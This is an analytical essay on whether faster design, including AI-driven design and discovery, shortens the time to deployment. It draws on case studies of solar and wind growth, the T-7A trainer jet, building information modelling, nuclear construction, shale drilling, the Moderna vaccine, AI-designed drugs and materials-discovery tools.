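China has built far more solar capacity than France ever built nuclear capacity, using much smaller units. It had about 1 gigawatt of solar in 2010. According to its National Energy Administration, it added about 277 gigawatts in 2024 and about 315 in 2025, bringing the total to roughly 1,200. The world added 647 gigawatts in 2025, according to figures from the think tank Ember cited in Grengy Solar's *Solar Leads Global Additions in 2025 As Wind Growth Accelerates* (2026), so China installed about half of that year's new solar capacity.

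Like several of Sovacool's countries, China adopted the technology late. Its boom began after solar power had already taken 55 years to go from the Bell cell to wide use in Germany. The Chinese figures show how fast construction can go once factories mass-produce a proven product. Each solar farm needs a layout and a grid connection, but it can use existing panel designs. Faster thinking would therefore probably save more time in developing the next generation of cells than in building any one farm.

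Small energy technologies, such as solar panels, have tended to spread faster than large ones, but the link is weak. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies by the cost of a single unit, from household devices to power plants costing billions of dollars. Those with cheaper units tended to climb from 1% to 50% of their market faster. However, unit cost accounts for only 22% of the variation in that time, so it is a poor way to predict how any one technology will do. Cars, for example, are relatively small but spread very slowly, because they needed new roads and changed where people lived and worked. French reactors spread quickly even though they were huge.

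Small units have a clearer advantage in how soon they are replaced. Unit cost accounts for 80% of the variation in how long the technologies last, and cheaper ones wear out sooner. AI-designed improvements should therefore reach people faster in batteries than in dams. Making thousands of copies also gives manufacturers more chances to learn. In Wilson and colleagues' data, costs tended to fall faster for smaller units as production grew.

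Size also affects cost overruns. In data on 350 power projects, Wilson and colleagues found that overruns tended to get worse as hydroelectric, nuclear and other thermal plants got larger, while larger solar and wind projects tended to do better. A large solar farm repeats the same small job many times, so a mistake on the first row of panels is cheap to correct on the second. But according to Wilson and colleagues, long-distance flights, steelmaking and cement have no small-scale substitute.

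The pace of a transition depends on profit as well as size. Grubler and colleagues cite a classic study of 12 industrial innovations in which Edwin Mansfield explained most of the differences in speed by the size of the investment and the profit that buyers expected. The tin can went from 1% to 50% adoption among American breweries in two years. In Mansfield's sample, an innovation that cost twice as much up front had to be 2.3 times as profitable to spread at the same speed. This fits the last section's point that a cheaper design can speed up adoption even if it arrives no earlier.

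### How fast can a country add wind and solar?

In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (2021), Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues measured each year's growth as a percentage of a country's total electricity supply. This measure shows how much a country is building, which market shares within a single industry can hide. They fitted S-curves to national data and found that, at the steepest point, a typical country was adding 0.8% of its supply a year from onshore wind, or 0.6% from solar. Half of the scenarios that keep global warming to 1.5°C require the world to add more than 1.3% of its supply a year from wind and 1.4% from solar.

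Countries that started late went through the early stages faster but didn't reach higher peaks. Chalmers University of Technology's *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change* quotes Cherp as saying there may be natural limits to the speed of expansion.

Solar has since grown faster than those figures. The 647 gigawatts of panels added in 2025 would produce 647 terawatt-hours a year, assuming the equivalent of 1,000 hours at full power. That is about 2% of the roughly 32,000 terawatt-hours the world uses. The same calculation for China gives about 3% of the country's supply, five times the typical peak that Cherp and colleagues found. This compares one record year with the peak of a fitted curve, and the 1,000 hours is a round number, but the gap is too wide for either to explain, so China has grown much faster than the countries that started earlier.

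Some forecasts by people who expect slow transitions also now look wrong. Sovacool cites a 2010 estimate by the energy researcher Peter Lund that solar could not supply 15% of the world's electricity before 2050. In 2025 solar generated about as much electricity as nuclear power, according to pv magazine's *Solar and wind take over global power growth in 2025* (2026). That is a little under a tenth of the world total. If the world keeps adding panels at the 2025 rate, solar will reach 15% around 2030.

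Wind power has grown less steadily. *Re-accelerating wind power in Europe* (2026) found that onshore wind largely stagnated there over the last fifteen years. Early slowdowns in large countries coincided with weaker government support. Growth picked up when governments restored the support and electricity prices rose, but the average pace stayed below the first peak. Faster turbine design couldn't have prevented governments from cutting subsidies, though much cheaper turbines might have made the cuts matter less.

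Two other recent papers suggest that such interruptions are normal. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) found that the growth of wind and solar typically accelerates only briefly, until they supply about 3% of a country's electricity. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) describes long stretches of fairly steady growth after that, with occasional bursts. In its central projections, both technologies grow about as fast as in scenarios that limit warming to 2°C.

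*Electricity in international comparison* (2025) instead finds that 25 years of data from various regions follow a logistic curve at a strikingly uniform rate. Combining countries into regions would smooth out national bursts, which may explain part of the difference. This matters for AI because an earlier start is worth the same under both descriptions, but the value of a steeper curve depends on which one is right. If growth settles into a steady pace at a 3% share, a cheaper design can steepen the curve only by raising that pace, which the grid or government policy may limit.

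### A ceiling with or without subsidies

*Glass Half Full* (Bermel, 2026), a July commentary from MIT's Center for Energy and Environmental Policy Research, makes a similar argument about the United States. It uses a computer model to compare two futures. One keeps the 2022 clean-energy tax credits and the Biden-era power-plant rules. The other drops those rules and follows the 2025 law that phases out the credits for wind and solar. Averaged over 2025 to 2035, the clean capacity added since 2021 in the second future is 74% of that in the first. Solar and batteries run about two and a half years behind the first future, and onshore wind more than eleven years behind.

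Both scenarios have the same limit on how fast developers can get permits, find sites, build and connect. Bermel concludes that bringing back the credits would move construction closer to that limit without raising it, and recommends easier permitting and more power lines instead.

However, the ceiling on yearly additions is an assumption. The model has no map of the grid, so its developers added the ceiling to represent the shortage of power lines and sites. The ceiling can't be limiting all construction in both scenarios, because then both would build the same amount. With fewer credits, the country builds about a quarter less, so money still limits the pace of some technologies, especially onshore wind, before the ceiling does.

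Some evidence from outside the model also suggests a real ceiling. In the first two years of the 2022 credits, construction set records but fell short of what analysts had expected. Bermel also cites the REPEAT Project, a group that models American energy policy. It estimates that the country would lose 80% of the emissions cuts the 2022 law was supposed to bring by 2030 if it kept expanding its transmission lines by 1% a year, but only 25% if it expanded them by 1.5% a year.

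An extra half a percent a year is a small change for such a large effect. Faster planning could provide part of it if routing and permitting take up as large a share of the time on other transmission lines as they did on SunZia, and if landowners, tribes and regulators also decide sooner.

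## When design software improved, did building speed up?

Aircraft makers, builders and oil companies moved much of their design work onto computers long before today's AI. Their delivery records since then are the closest thing we have to a test of whether faster design leads to faster deployment. A US Air Force training jet is a good first case because its makers said digital design would get it built quickly.

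### The T-7A trainer

The T-7A Red Hawk is a two-seat jet that Boeing and the Swedish company Saab designed to train American pilots for modern fighters. It will replace the T-38 Talon, which entered service in 1961. It is the first Air Force aircraft that engineers designed and built with "all-digital methods", according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force greenlights T-7A Red Hawk for production following Milestone C*. Digital engineering means designing and testing a product in linked computer models before and while building it. The aim was to streamline development, production and maintenance.

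On Boeing's earlier aircraft, the people who would build and maintain the plane saw little of the design until the first parts were on order, when changes were expensive. On the T-7A, they worked with the model from the start, and every engineering discipline signed off on every release. The National Academies' *Digital Transformation in the Department of the Air Force* (2025) credits this approach with several features that made the jet easier to assemble and repair. Boeing also sent its models straight to suppliers and the factory floor, without first converting them to two-dimensional drawings.

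Boeing says it took the jet from firm concept to first flight in 36 months, with 80% fewer assembly hours. The first prototype flew in December 2016, 21 months before Boeing won the Air Force contract. When the Air Force signed, it expected to begin operational use in 2024.

The two prototypes were a poor guide to the finished product. The Pentagon's test office will leave the prototypes' data out of its final evaluation because they differ so much from the five test aircraft that followed, according to DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*. In 2023 government inspectors found more than 8,000 differences between those five test aircraft and the contract specifications.

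The escape system caused the worst trouble. The T-38's designers had only men in mind, and the Air Force wanted the T-7A to be safe for pilots of many more sizes. To test an ejection, engineers accelerate a cockpit on a sled along a rail to flying speed and fire out a manikin. Tests in 2021 suggested a risk of concussion and of spinal, neck and eye injuries. Air Force Times reported that the largest manikins barely met the safety standard and the smaller ones did worse. The next sled test came more than 15 months later, in February 2023. The last one, which simulated an ejection at 550 knots, did not take place until the autumn of 2026, and final qualification was still ahead (Comoglio, 2026, *US Air Force Completes Final T-7A Red Hawk Escape System Sled Test*).

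The jet's wings rocked in flight when its nose was at a steep angle to the oncoming air, and the flight-control software needed repeated changes. In 2023 Boeing expected to finish the software by the middle of that year. The Air Force's experts more accurately predicted five or six more revisions, each taking up to six months. A version delivered at the end of 2024 had all the main functions, but Boeing now estimates it will need five more releases to give the Air Force a usable first aircraft.

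Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, acknowledged in May 2023 that people had "over-hyped" digital design. He said it helped little with a design unlike any before it. "Having digital doesn't give you better knowledge about how it's going to work," he told reporters, according to Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says*. He still called it a significant improvement and credited it with notable savings in cost and time.

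The dates have since moved again:

| Step | Earlier plan | Date as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to build the first small batches | December 2023 | 23 April 2026 |
| First operational use | 2024 | Autumn 2027 |
| First new pilots train in it | – | Spring 2028 |
| Most development testing finished | – | April 2028 |
| Decision on full-rate production | September 2025 | Fiscal 2029 (October 2028 to September 2029) |

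The April approval covered 14 aircraft for $219 million (Air Force Times, *Air Force clears T-7A Red Hawk for low-rate production*, 2026). In November, *Too easy to fly?* (Seck, 2026) reported that the Air Force was still waiting for the jet to formally enter service, which could happen in 2027.

If the firm concept dates from the end of 2013, the programme will have taken about 14 years to reach first operational use, and the celebrated 36 months to first flight are about a fifth of that. If older methods had needed six years to get a prototype into the air, and everything else had stayed the same, the programme would have taken 17 years. Halving the time to first flight would then have made the whole programme about 1.2 times as fast.

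The 2027 date also depends on the Air Force's decision, around 2025, to stop holding the T-7A back for abilities that the T-38 doesn't have and to accept a roughly equivalent aircraft while testing continued. As with the grid rules in Texas, dropping a requirement saved time that better engineering had not. Breaking Defense's June 2026 investigation, *Inside the secret struggles of the Air Force's T-7 Red Hawk*, found that the jet could not yet fly in the rain because water might get in around its access panels. It also found that the first 82 aircraft would carry a "serious" airworthiness risk because Boeing had not obtained certain data on safety-critical parts from its suppliers.

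### Were the digital tools only half used?

Supporters of digital engineering can reply that the T-7A never gave it a fair trial. Boeing's contract did not require it to hand over its system models. It had to supply flat drawings along with three-dimensional models of the parts, and none of these before a late design review. The Air Force's plan for the programme also failed to describe how its testers would get timely access to Boeing's test data and digital model, as the auditors behind GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.)

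The programme also has no plans for a digital twin or a digital thread, the two tools that GAO regards as central. A digital twin is a virtual copy of the product that updates automatically with data from the real one. A digital thread gives everyone involved access to the same current data throughout the product's life. A source with direct knowledge of the programme told Breaking Defense that the Air Force had "no digital anything" for the T-7. The official in charge of training aircraft disagreed and said digital tools had sped up design and assembly.

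Both could be right. Boeing used its models thoroughly in design and on the factory floor, where the early gains appeared. The Air Force had much less to work with for testing and maintaining the jet, and that work took years.

A complete shared model probably could not have saved much time on the escape system. Engineers did not know how a small pilot's neck would fare in the new seat, and they could trust a simulation only after checking it against sled tests. A shared model might have shortened the 15 months between two of those tests, if analysis and redesign took up much of that time. The model would have had to be very detailed to help with the leaking panels.

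The case is better for the parts data. By January 2023, more than three years after the contractual deadline, Boeing had delivered only a third of the list of parts that the Air Force needed to maintain the aircraft. A government source told Breaking Defense that Boeing took an enormous amount of time to decide what to do about each new problem because it did not know enough about what it had built. Good digital records ought to make those decisions faster.

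Engineering analysis, as well as hardware, appears to have held up the flight tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) attributes the latest delays largely to extra engineering analysis, slow software work, and aircraft grounded by shortages of spare parts and maintenance staff. An internal presentation from March 2026 described a backlog of analysis, made worse by a shortage of people, that limited which tests the pilots could fly next. By June, the T-7A had flown about 344 hours of tests, or two weeks in the air, in the nearly eight years since the contract was signed. Much of the remaining time was unavoidable, since jets need maintenance and a new one has to be built first. But an AI system that could clear the analysis backlog would probably have sped up testing until the shortage of spare parts became the limit.

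So the reply explains some of the delay, though probably not the part due to the escape system. A better test would compare programmes that used the full set of tools with similar ones that didn't, but there are hardly any to compare. Of the 48 major weapon programmes GAO surveyed, only four had built or planned a full digital twin. One is the Army's new assault aircraft, which the Army chose as a pioneer of digital engineering. Its first flight is due in early 2028. A 2024 review found a high risk that it would miss its schedule and that production could start up to 18 months late. Army leaders have since decided to bring production forward by 18 months.

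Across major American weapon programmes, the expected time to deliver a first usable capability averaged 10 years in 2019, about 12 in 2025 and over 12 in July 2026. GAO expects the average to rise further because several programmes are postponing intermediate steps without changing their delivery dates. The mix of programmes changed between these counts, and few of them use digital engineering fully, so the rising average can't show that digital engineering fails.

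GAO puts more weight on programmes that start before their technology is ready. Between 2018 and 2025, 40 programmes entered a fast route meant to take five years, 18 of them with immature technology. Tests then get the blame for problems that were there from the start and for schedules that assumed the tests would go well. The T-7A doesn't look so bad by this standard, with about nine years expected from contract to first use, although Boeing had already done the prototype work and a trainer is simpler to build than a submarine.

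### Fifty years of building software

Construction has a much longer record with design software. The drafting program AutoCAD went on sale in 1982, and during the 2000s many firms moved to building information modelling (BIM), in which architects and engineers put the walls, pipes and cables into a single three-dimensional model that also holds details such as materials and quantities. The software can detect a pipe that runs through a beam before anyone installs either. In surveys by McGraw-Hill Construction, the share of North American building firms that used BIM rose from 28% in 2007 to 71% in 2012.

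American builders did not become more productive over this period. Value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, according to *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2023). Value added is the value of the industry's output minus the cost of the materials and services it bought, adjusted for inflation. Output per hour in the whole economy more than doubled over the same 50 years.

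A fall that large might reflect bad data, and the adjustment for inflation is the obvious weak point. If a new house costs more because it is better, and statisticians treat the whole increase as inflation, they will understate what builders produced. Goolsbee and Syverson also counted homes and square feet of housing per worker, which need no price index. Those measures were flat or falling over several decades too, and improvements in the quality of homes didn't explain it. Garcia and Molloy (2023), in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, found some quality improvements that the official price indexes miss, but not enough to change the picture of weak growth.

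The decline in construction productivity started around 1970, well before AutoCAD, so software can't have started it. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, by D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, attributes much of it to local land-use rules. These rules keep projects small, which keeps building firms small and gives them less reason to invest in better methods. The paper notes that homes built per worker rose strongly between 1940 and 1970, when developers could build whole suburbs at a time. If this explanation is right, BIM arrived in an industry that was badly placed to benefit from it.

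Productivity is also different from speed. A builder can finish sooner by putting twice as many people on a site, even if output per worker falls. To learn how the software affects schedules, we need studies of projects that used it, and the most quoted of these are the ones I would trust least. *Building Information Modeling (BIM)* (Azhar, 2011) reports that a Stanford University research centre examined 32 large projects and found that BIM cut the time needed to produce a cost estimate by up to 80%, but shortened the whole project by at most 7%.

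Even at these upper limits, the estimators worked five times as fast but the building went up only 1.08 times as fast. *The project benefits of Building Information Modelling (BIM)* (Bryde, Broquetas and Volm, 2013) reviews published accounts of 35 projects. About a third reported saving time, and a few reported losing it. The true average effect could well be smaller, because people are more likely to write up successes and neither set of projects had a matched comparison group without BIM.

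A building project also involves an architect, several engineers, a main contractor and many subcontractors, each with their own contract and often their own software. The architect may not want to be liable for a contractor's use of the model. As with the T-7A, one company can have an excellent model while the people who need it next work from drawings.

### Why reactors take so long

Nuclear plants combine the difficulties of a building site with those of a complicated machine. American reactors that started up in the 1970s had typically taken about six years to build, and those of the 1980s ten or eleven. The dates in the International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor database show how much the times have varied since:

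| First power | Reactor | Years from start of construction |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Point Beach 1, United States | 3 |
| 1977 | Fessenheim 1, France | 6 |
| 1985 | Palo Verde 1, United States | 9 |
| 1996 | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, Japan | 3 |
| 1996 | Chooz B1, France | 13 |
| 2002 | Ling Ao 1, China | 5 |
| 2018 | Sanmen 1, China | 9 |
| 2020 | Fuqing 5, China | 6 |
| 2023 | Vogtle 3, United States | 10 |
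| 2024 | Flamanville 3, France | 17 |

These are examples, not averages, but they rule out any simple link between design tools and building speed. Engineers drew Point Beach by hand. The designers of Vogtle and Flamanville had far better computers, but their plants took three to five times as long to build. The Japanese plant was built as quickly as Point Beach, using three-dimensional computer models to plan the work and very large prefabricated modules to carry it out. French builders slowed down as they moved to larger reactors and then to a new design, which reduced the benefit of repetition.

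*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) traces where the extra money went in American plants. Later plants of a standard design cost more than the first, although one would expect practice to lower the cost. More than half of the rise in cost between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase. In recent plants, workers installed materials at as little as one-thirteenth of the rate the industry had assumed.

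Eash-Gates and colleagues studied cost, but many of the causes they identified also cause delays. They cite an older survey in which craft workers were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, mostly because tools or materials were missing, the work area was overcrowded, or another crew was in the way. Better scheduling could help with all of these problems, but somebody would have to know each morning which deliveries have arrived and which welds have failed inspection. The researchers recommend designs that use less material, rely more on automated construction, and cope better with problems on site.

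The recent projects fit this account. Vogtle's two new reactors in Georgia were due in 2016 and 2017 and opened in 2023 and 2024. Construction began before the detailed design was complete, a factory delivered modules that needed rework, and the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. An AI able to finish and check the drawings before construction began might have saved years, and this is probably the best argument that faster design could speed up reactor construction. At Flamanville in Normandy, inspectors found faulty welds that workers had to redo, and such an AI could not have done those repairs.

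Repetition seems to speed up building when the design stays the same. EDF, which is building two identical reactors at Hinkley Point in England, says work on the second is going 20 to 30% faster than it did on the first.

### Shale drilling, where speed did improve

American shale companies are the best counterexample. To extract oil or gas from shale, a crew drills down a mile or more, turns the drill sideways, and follows a thin layer of rock for a long distance. Another crew then fractures the rock with high-pressure fluid. Sound-wave surveys show where the layer lies, and sensors behind the drill bit measure its position and the type of rock around it, so the crew can steer while drilling. Engineers also compare data from each well with data from earlier ones.

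Southwestern Energy, which drilled in the Fayetteville shale in Arkansas, took about 17 days to drill an average horizontal well in 2007. By 2012 it took under 7 days, even though the horizontal section had grown from about 2,700 feet to 4,800 feet.

Software was only part of the reason drilling got faster. Drill bits also improved, and companies introduced rigs that could move themselves a few yards to the next well without being taken apart. I know of no way to use the company's averages to separate the effect of data analysis from the effects of these changes. But the imaging and steering clearly mattered, because drilling a long well quickly is a waste of time if the well strays out of the right layer.

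Better information helped drilling much more than reactor construction, partly because drilling crews get more attempts. A rig that takes seven days to drill a well and three to get to the next drills about 36 wells a year. Suppose the crew learns enough from each well to cut the next one's drilling time by 3%. After 36 lessons, the drilling time is down by two-thirds. A programme that gets one such lesson every 15 months, like the T-7A's escape system at its slowest, gets four in five years and cuts its time by 11%.

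The crew also learns the same week how a change affected drilling time, and within months how it affected the flow of gas. A bad well costs a few million dollars, so a company can afford to try things. Companies don't experiment this way with a reactor that takes ten years to build.

The operator of a gas well is largely in charge of the project. It chooses the site, the design and the contractors, and it owns the data. American landowners often own the gas beneath their land and receive a share of the revenue, which gives them a reason to agree to drilling. Kellogg (2011), in *Learning by Drilling*, found that an oil company and a drilling contractor in Texas became more productive as they gained experience working together, beyond what each had learned separately. Construction projects usually bring together a new group of firms, which separate when the work is finished.

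Even shale companies learned less than they could have. Covert, in *Experiential and Social Learning in Firms*, studied hydraulic fracturing in North Dakota, where the state publishes data on every well. By the end of 2011, companies were earning only about two-thirds of the profit they could have made with the best choice of water and sand. Most of them gave too much weight to data from their own wells and too little to data from their competitors' wells. AI could plausibly close this gap.

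Faster drilling did not always deliver gas or oil sooner, either. At times companies had thousands of wells drilled but not yet fractured, because they were waiting for fracturing crews, pipelines or better prices. Shale, too, had a long formative phase before its years of quick improvement. Mitchell Energy drilled its first well in the Barnett shale in Texas in 1981, but did not find a cheap way to fracture the rock until the late 1990s.

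Solar farms and batteries consist of many small units, so they are more like shale wells than reactors. A power line like SunZia is more like a reactor.

### What would have happened without the software?

None of these histories compares the same project with and without the software. Without it, the T-7A might have taken even longer, and building productivity might have fallen by 50% instead of 40%. A slow project that used good software shows that the software wasn't enough to make the project fast, but it doesn't show that the software had no effect.

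The T-38 and T-7A schedules are hard to compare because the jets had to meet different requirements. The T-38, designed without digital tools, first flew in 1959 and entered service in 1961, while the T-7A will need almost eleven years to get from first flight to operational use. But the T-38's designers didn't have to accommodate smaller pilots, write flight-control software, or link the jet to simulators on the ground. Engineers often use better tools to attempt something more complicated, which improves the product without shortening the schedule. Modern buildings have far more wiring and ductwork than those of 1970, and reactors have more safety systems.

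Good software can also make people overconfident. Boeing chose an all-digital design partly to help it win the T-7 contract, and it bid too low. It has lost $3.2 billion on the programme so far. Digital design may have contributed to Boeing's optimism. The schedule was also never realistic, which makes the later delays look worse than they are.

Past software may also be a poor guide to AI, because it still needed engineers to operate it. Engineers using a drafting program had to decide where the pipe should go, and the T-7A's flight data went unanalysed until people could get to them. An AI system that could do this work itself would ease a staff shortage that earlier tools left in place, but on the T-7A it would still have had to wait for the next sled test.

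## Does finding a better material, drug or mine sooner bring it into use sooner?

The aircraft makers and builders in the last section used software to design products whose basic technology already existed. AI can also search for something new, such as a medicine, a battery material or an undiscovered copper deposit. How much sooner people can use it depends on how much of the wait comes before the discovery. For Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, almost all of the wait came after the discovery.

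### A vaccine designed in two days

The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells follow the instructions to make the virus's spike protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. The designers needed only the virus's genetic sequence to start work. The last date below comes from Health Desk, and the others come from Gigafact.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the previous step |
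|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the genetic sequence | – |
| 13 January | Moderna finalises its design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna completes the first batch for trials | 25 |
| 24 February | The batch ships | 17 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer gets a dose | 21 |
| 18 December | US regulators authorise emergency use | 277 |

Designing the vaccine took two of the 342 days, so an instant design would have saved less than 1% of the time. Making the first batch took more than ten times as long as designing it.

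The two days leave out a lot of earlier design work. Researchers studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had already worked out how to hold its spike protein in the shape it has before it fuses with a cell. According to *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines*, Moderna's design built on that research, changing two of the new virus's spike protein building blocks to lock it in that shape. Moderna had also run nine trials of mRNA vaccines, with more than 2,000 volunteers, since December 2015. The vaccine took five years if counted from the first of those trials.

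A new vaccine takes five to ten years to develop on average, and trials take up most of that time, according to *Accelerating vaccine trials* (Humphreys and Eaton, 2021). A developer normally runs a small trial for safety, a larger one to choose the dose, and a much larger one to find out whether the vaccine prevents disease. In 2020 companies merged some of these phases or ran them at the same time, as GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes. They did some animal studies during the human trials instead of before them. Some also reused data from other vaccines that had the same delivery method but a different target.

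Companies also started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have been worthless, so a company risking its own money would usually wait for the trial results, adding the manufacturing time to the trial time. The two could overlap because the US government took on some of the financial risk. By the end of 2020, it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines.

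It is hard to say how many years each of these measures saved, but faster design can't account for most of the saving, because an ordinary vaccine spends most of its five to ten years of development in trials. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* likewise credits earlier research on related viruses and investment in manufacturing before the vaccines were shown to work.

Some steps still had to happen in order. Every company collected safety and antibody data from a small group before starting a large trial, and regulators wanted about two months of monitoring after the second dose. The large trials also had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus. Moderna based its final result on 196 people who fell ill, of whom 185 had received a placebo and 11 the vaccine, an efficacy of about 94% (Baden, El Sahly and colleagues, 2021, *Efficacy and Safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2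 Vaccine*). Those cases accumulated within months because the virus was spreading fast, and the same trial could have taken years for a rarer disease.

After the Covid-19 vaccines were authorised, production limited supply. By 31 January 2021 the two authorised manufacturers had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they were due to supply by the end of March. One plant told GAO it was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. Manufacturers also lacked trained staff, so the Department of Defense lent quality-control workers to two sites.

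### Why better tools did not make drugs cheaper to develop

Ordinary drug development became less productive for decades while its tools improved. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. Over the same period, DNA sequencing, computer-aided drug design and automated chemical screening came into use or became far cheaper. Scannell and colleagues named the trend Eroom's law in 2012, after Moore's law of computer chips, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

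Part of the explanation is that a new drug has to beat the cheap copies of old drugs that appear when patents expire. These copies made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% now. Companies therefore turn to diseases that have resisted treatment, such as advanced Alzheimer's. They have plenty of ideas for treating these diseases, but their laboratory tests are bad at predicting which will work in patients.

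Scannell argues that the quality of such a test matters more than the number of compounds a company can put through it. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the true quality of the candidates follows a bell curve, and the test's scores have a correlation ρ with true quality. If the company picks the highest-scoring candidate out of N, then on average:

true quality of the pick = ρ × (expected highest score among N candidates)

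Measured in standard deviations above an average candidate, the results are:

| | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| ρ = 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

Testing a hundred times as many candidate drugs makes the chosen one about half again as good, while doubling the correlation between test results and effects in patients makes it twice as good. AI that proposes more molecules is therefore less useful than AI that predicts how they will affect patients, which requires reliable patient data. Scannell thinks the existing data on the hardest diseases are too poor, and expects AI to have only a modest effect on the drug industry in the near term.

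He wrote this before the current generation of AI, and the trend had already turned. Approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, when there were 20 to 30 a year. Much of the improvement came from drugs for rare genetic diseases, for which researchers can build good laboratory tests. As a result, the typical new drug now has fewer eligible patients. Eroom's law also measures cost, not how long any one drug took.

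### How far AI-designed drugs have got

As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). People dispute whether it counts as an AI drug, because the company behind it, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

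Nimbus started work on the drug in 2016 with the software firm Schrödinger. The pill blocks a protein called TYK2, which helps drive inflammation. It was hard to block TYK2 without also blocking three very similar proteins, and blocking those causes side effects. The team had already designed one candidate when scientists at a rival, Bristol Myers Squibb, showed that a different part of TYK2 made a better target. The team switched to that part, found promising starting points in three months and chose a new candidate within two years, according to Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor*.

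If the switch came in early 2017, soon after one of the rival's papers, the team had its drug by about 2019. Trials and review will have taken another eight years. Extrapolations' *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, also published by Schrödinger, describes how the software assessed more than 13,000 compounds, which would have taken over five years in a laboratory. If that estimate is right, the software cut a fifteen-year project to ten years, making it 1.5 times as fast.

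But without the software, chemists would probably have made and tested fewer than 13,000 compounds and settled for a worse one. In a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, against 14% for Bristol Myers Squibb's pill, which went on sale in 2022. So the software may have done more to improve the drug than to make it available sooner.

A better drug can shorten some of the testing because a larger effect can be detected with fewer patients. A trial needs about 80 patients in each group to reliably detect a difference of 35% against 14%, but about 800 for 20% against 14%. Takeda, which bought the drug in 2023, still tested it on nearly 3,000 people, and a number like that is hard to avoid when testing for safety. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least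 once. Patients also need time to respond. AJMC (2025) reported that response rates in the final-stage trials were still improving at week 24.

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a lung-scarring disease, is better described as AI-discovered, because the company used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial in 71 patients. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres with a placebo. This is encouraging but far from proof, because each group had only about 18 people.

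Other candidates have failed, including a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics found with AI. It never got beyond an early trial, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Bilodeau reports that AI-discovered drugs tend to do better than others in Phase 1, the first small safety trials, but may lose that advantage later.

According to the FDA's round figures, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% pass Phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 25 to 30% pass Phase 3, so about 6 in 100 pass all three. If AI raised the Phase 1 rate to 85%, that number would rise to between 7 and 8, whereas doubling the Phase 2 rate would raise it to almost 13. With the higher Phase 2 rate, patients might get a working drug years sooner if companies are trying one idea at a time for their disease, because each failed attempt takes several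 years.

These limits are on testing and have little to do with construction. Companies can often make a new pill in an existing plant, but finding out whether its benefits last a year takes a year. A new drug can therefore take a decade to come into use even when companies have to build almost nothing.

### Predicting and making new materials

New batteries, magnets and solar cells need both testing and factories. Chemists used to search for their materials by trying one recipe after another. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME greatly enlarged the list of candidates. The software swapped some of the elements in known crystals and used a neural network to estimate the energy of each new crystal. A slower calculation based on quantum physics checked the best ones, and the network learned from the results.

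Researchers used GNoME to look for stable crystals, which would not release energy by breaking up into other compounds. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, reported 2.2 million candidates, about 380,000 of them stable enough to recommend. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals. A chemist who knows that a crystal is stable still has to find out how to make it, whether it conducts electricity well and what it would cost.

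A-Lab, a robotic system at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was designed to speed up the making of new materials. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and examined the product with X-rays. If the yield was low, the software proposed another recipe. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

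Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed that result in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluding that A-Lab had made no new materials. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the lab had probably made a known compound. The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in the real product two similar elements can share positions at random. The two structures produce similar X-ray patterns, and the automatic analysis was not good enough to tell them apart.

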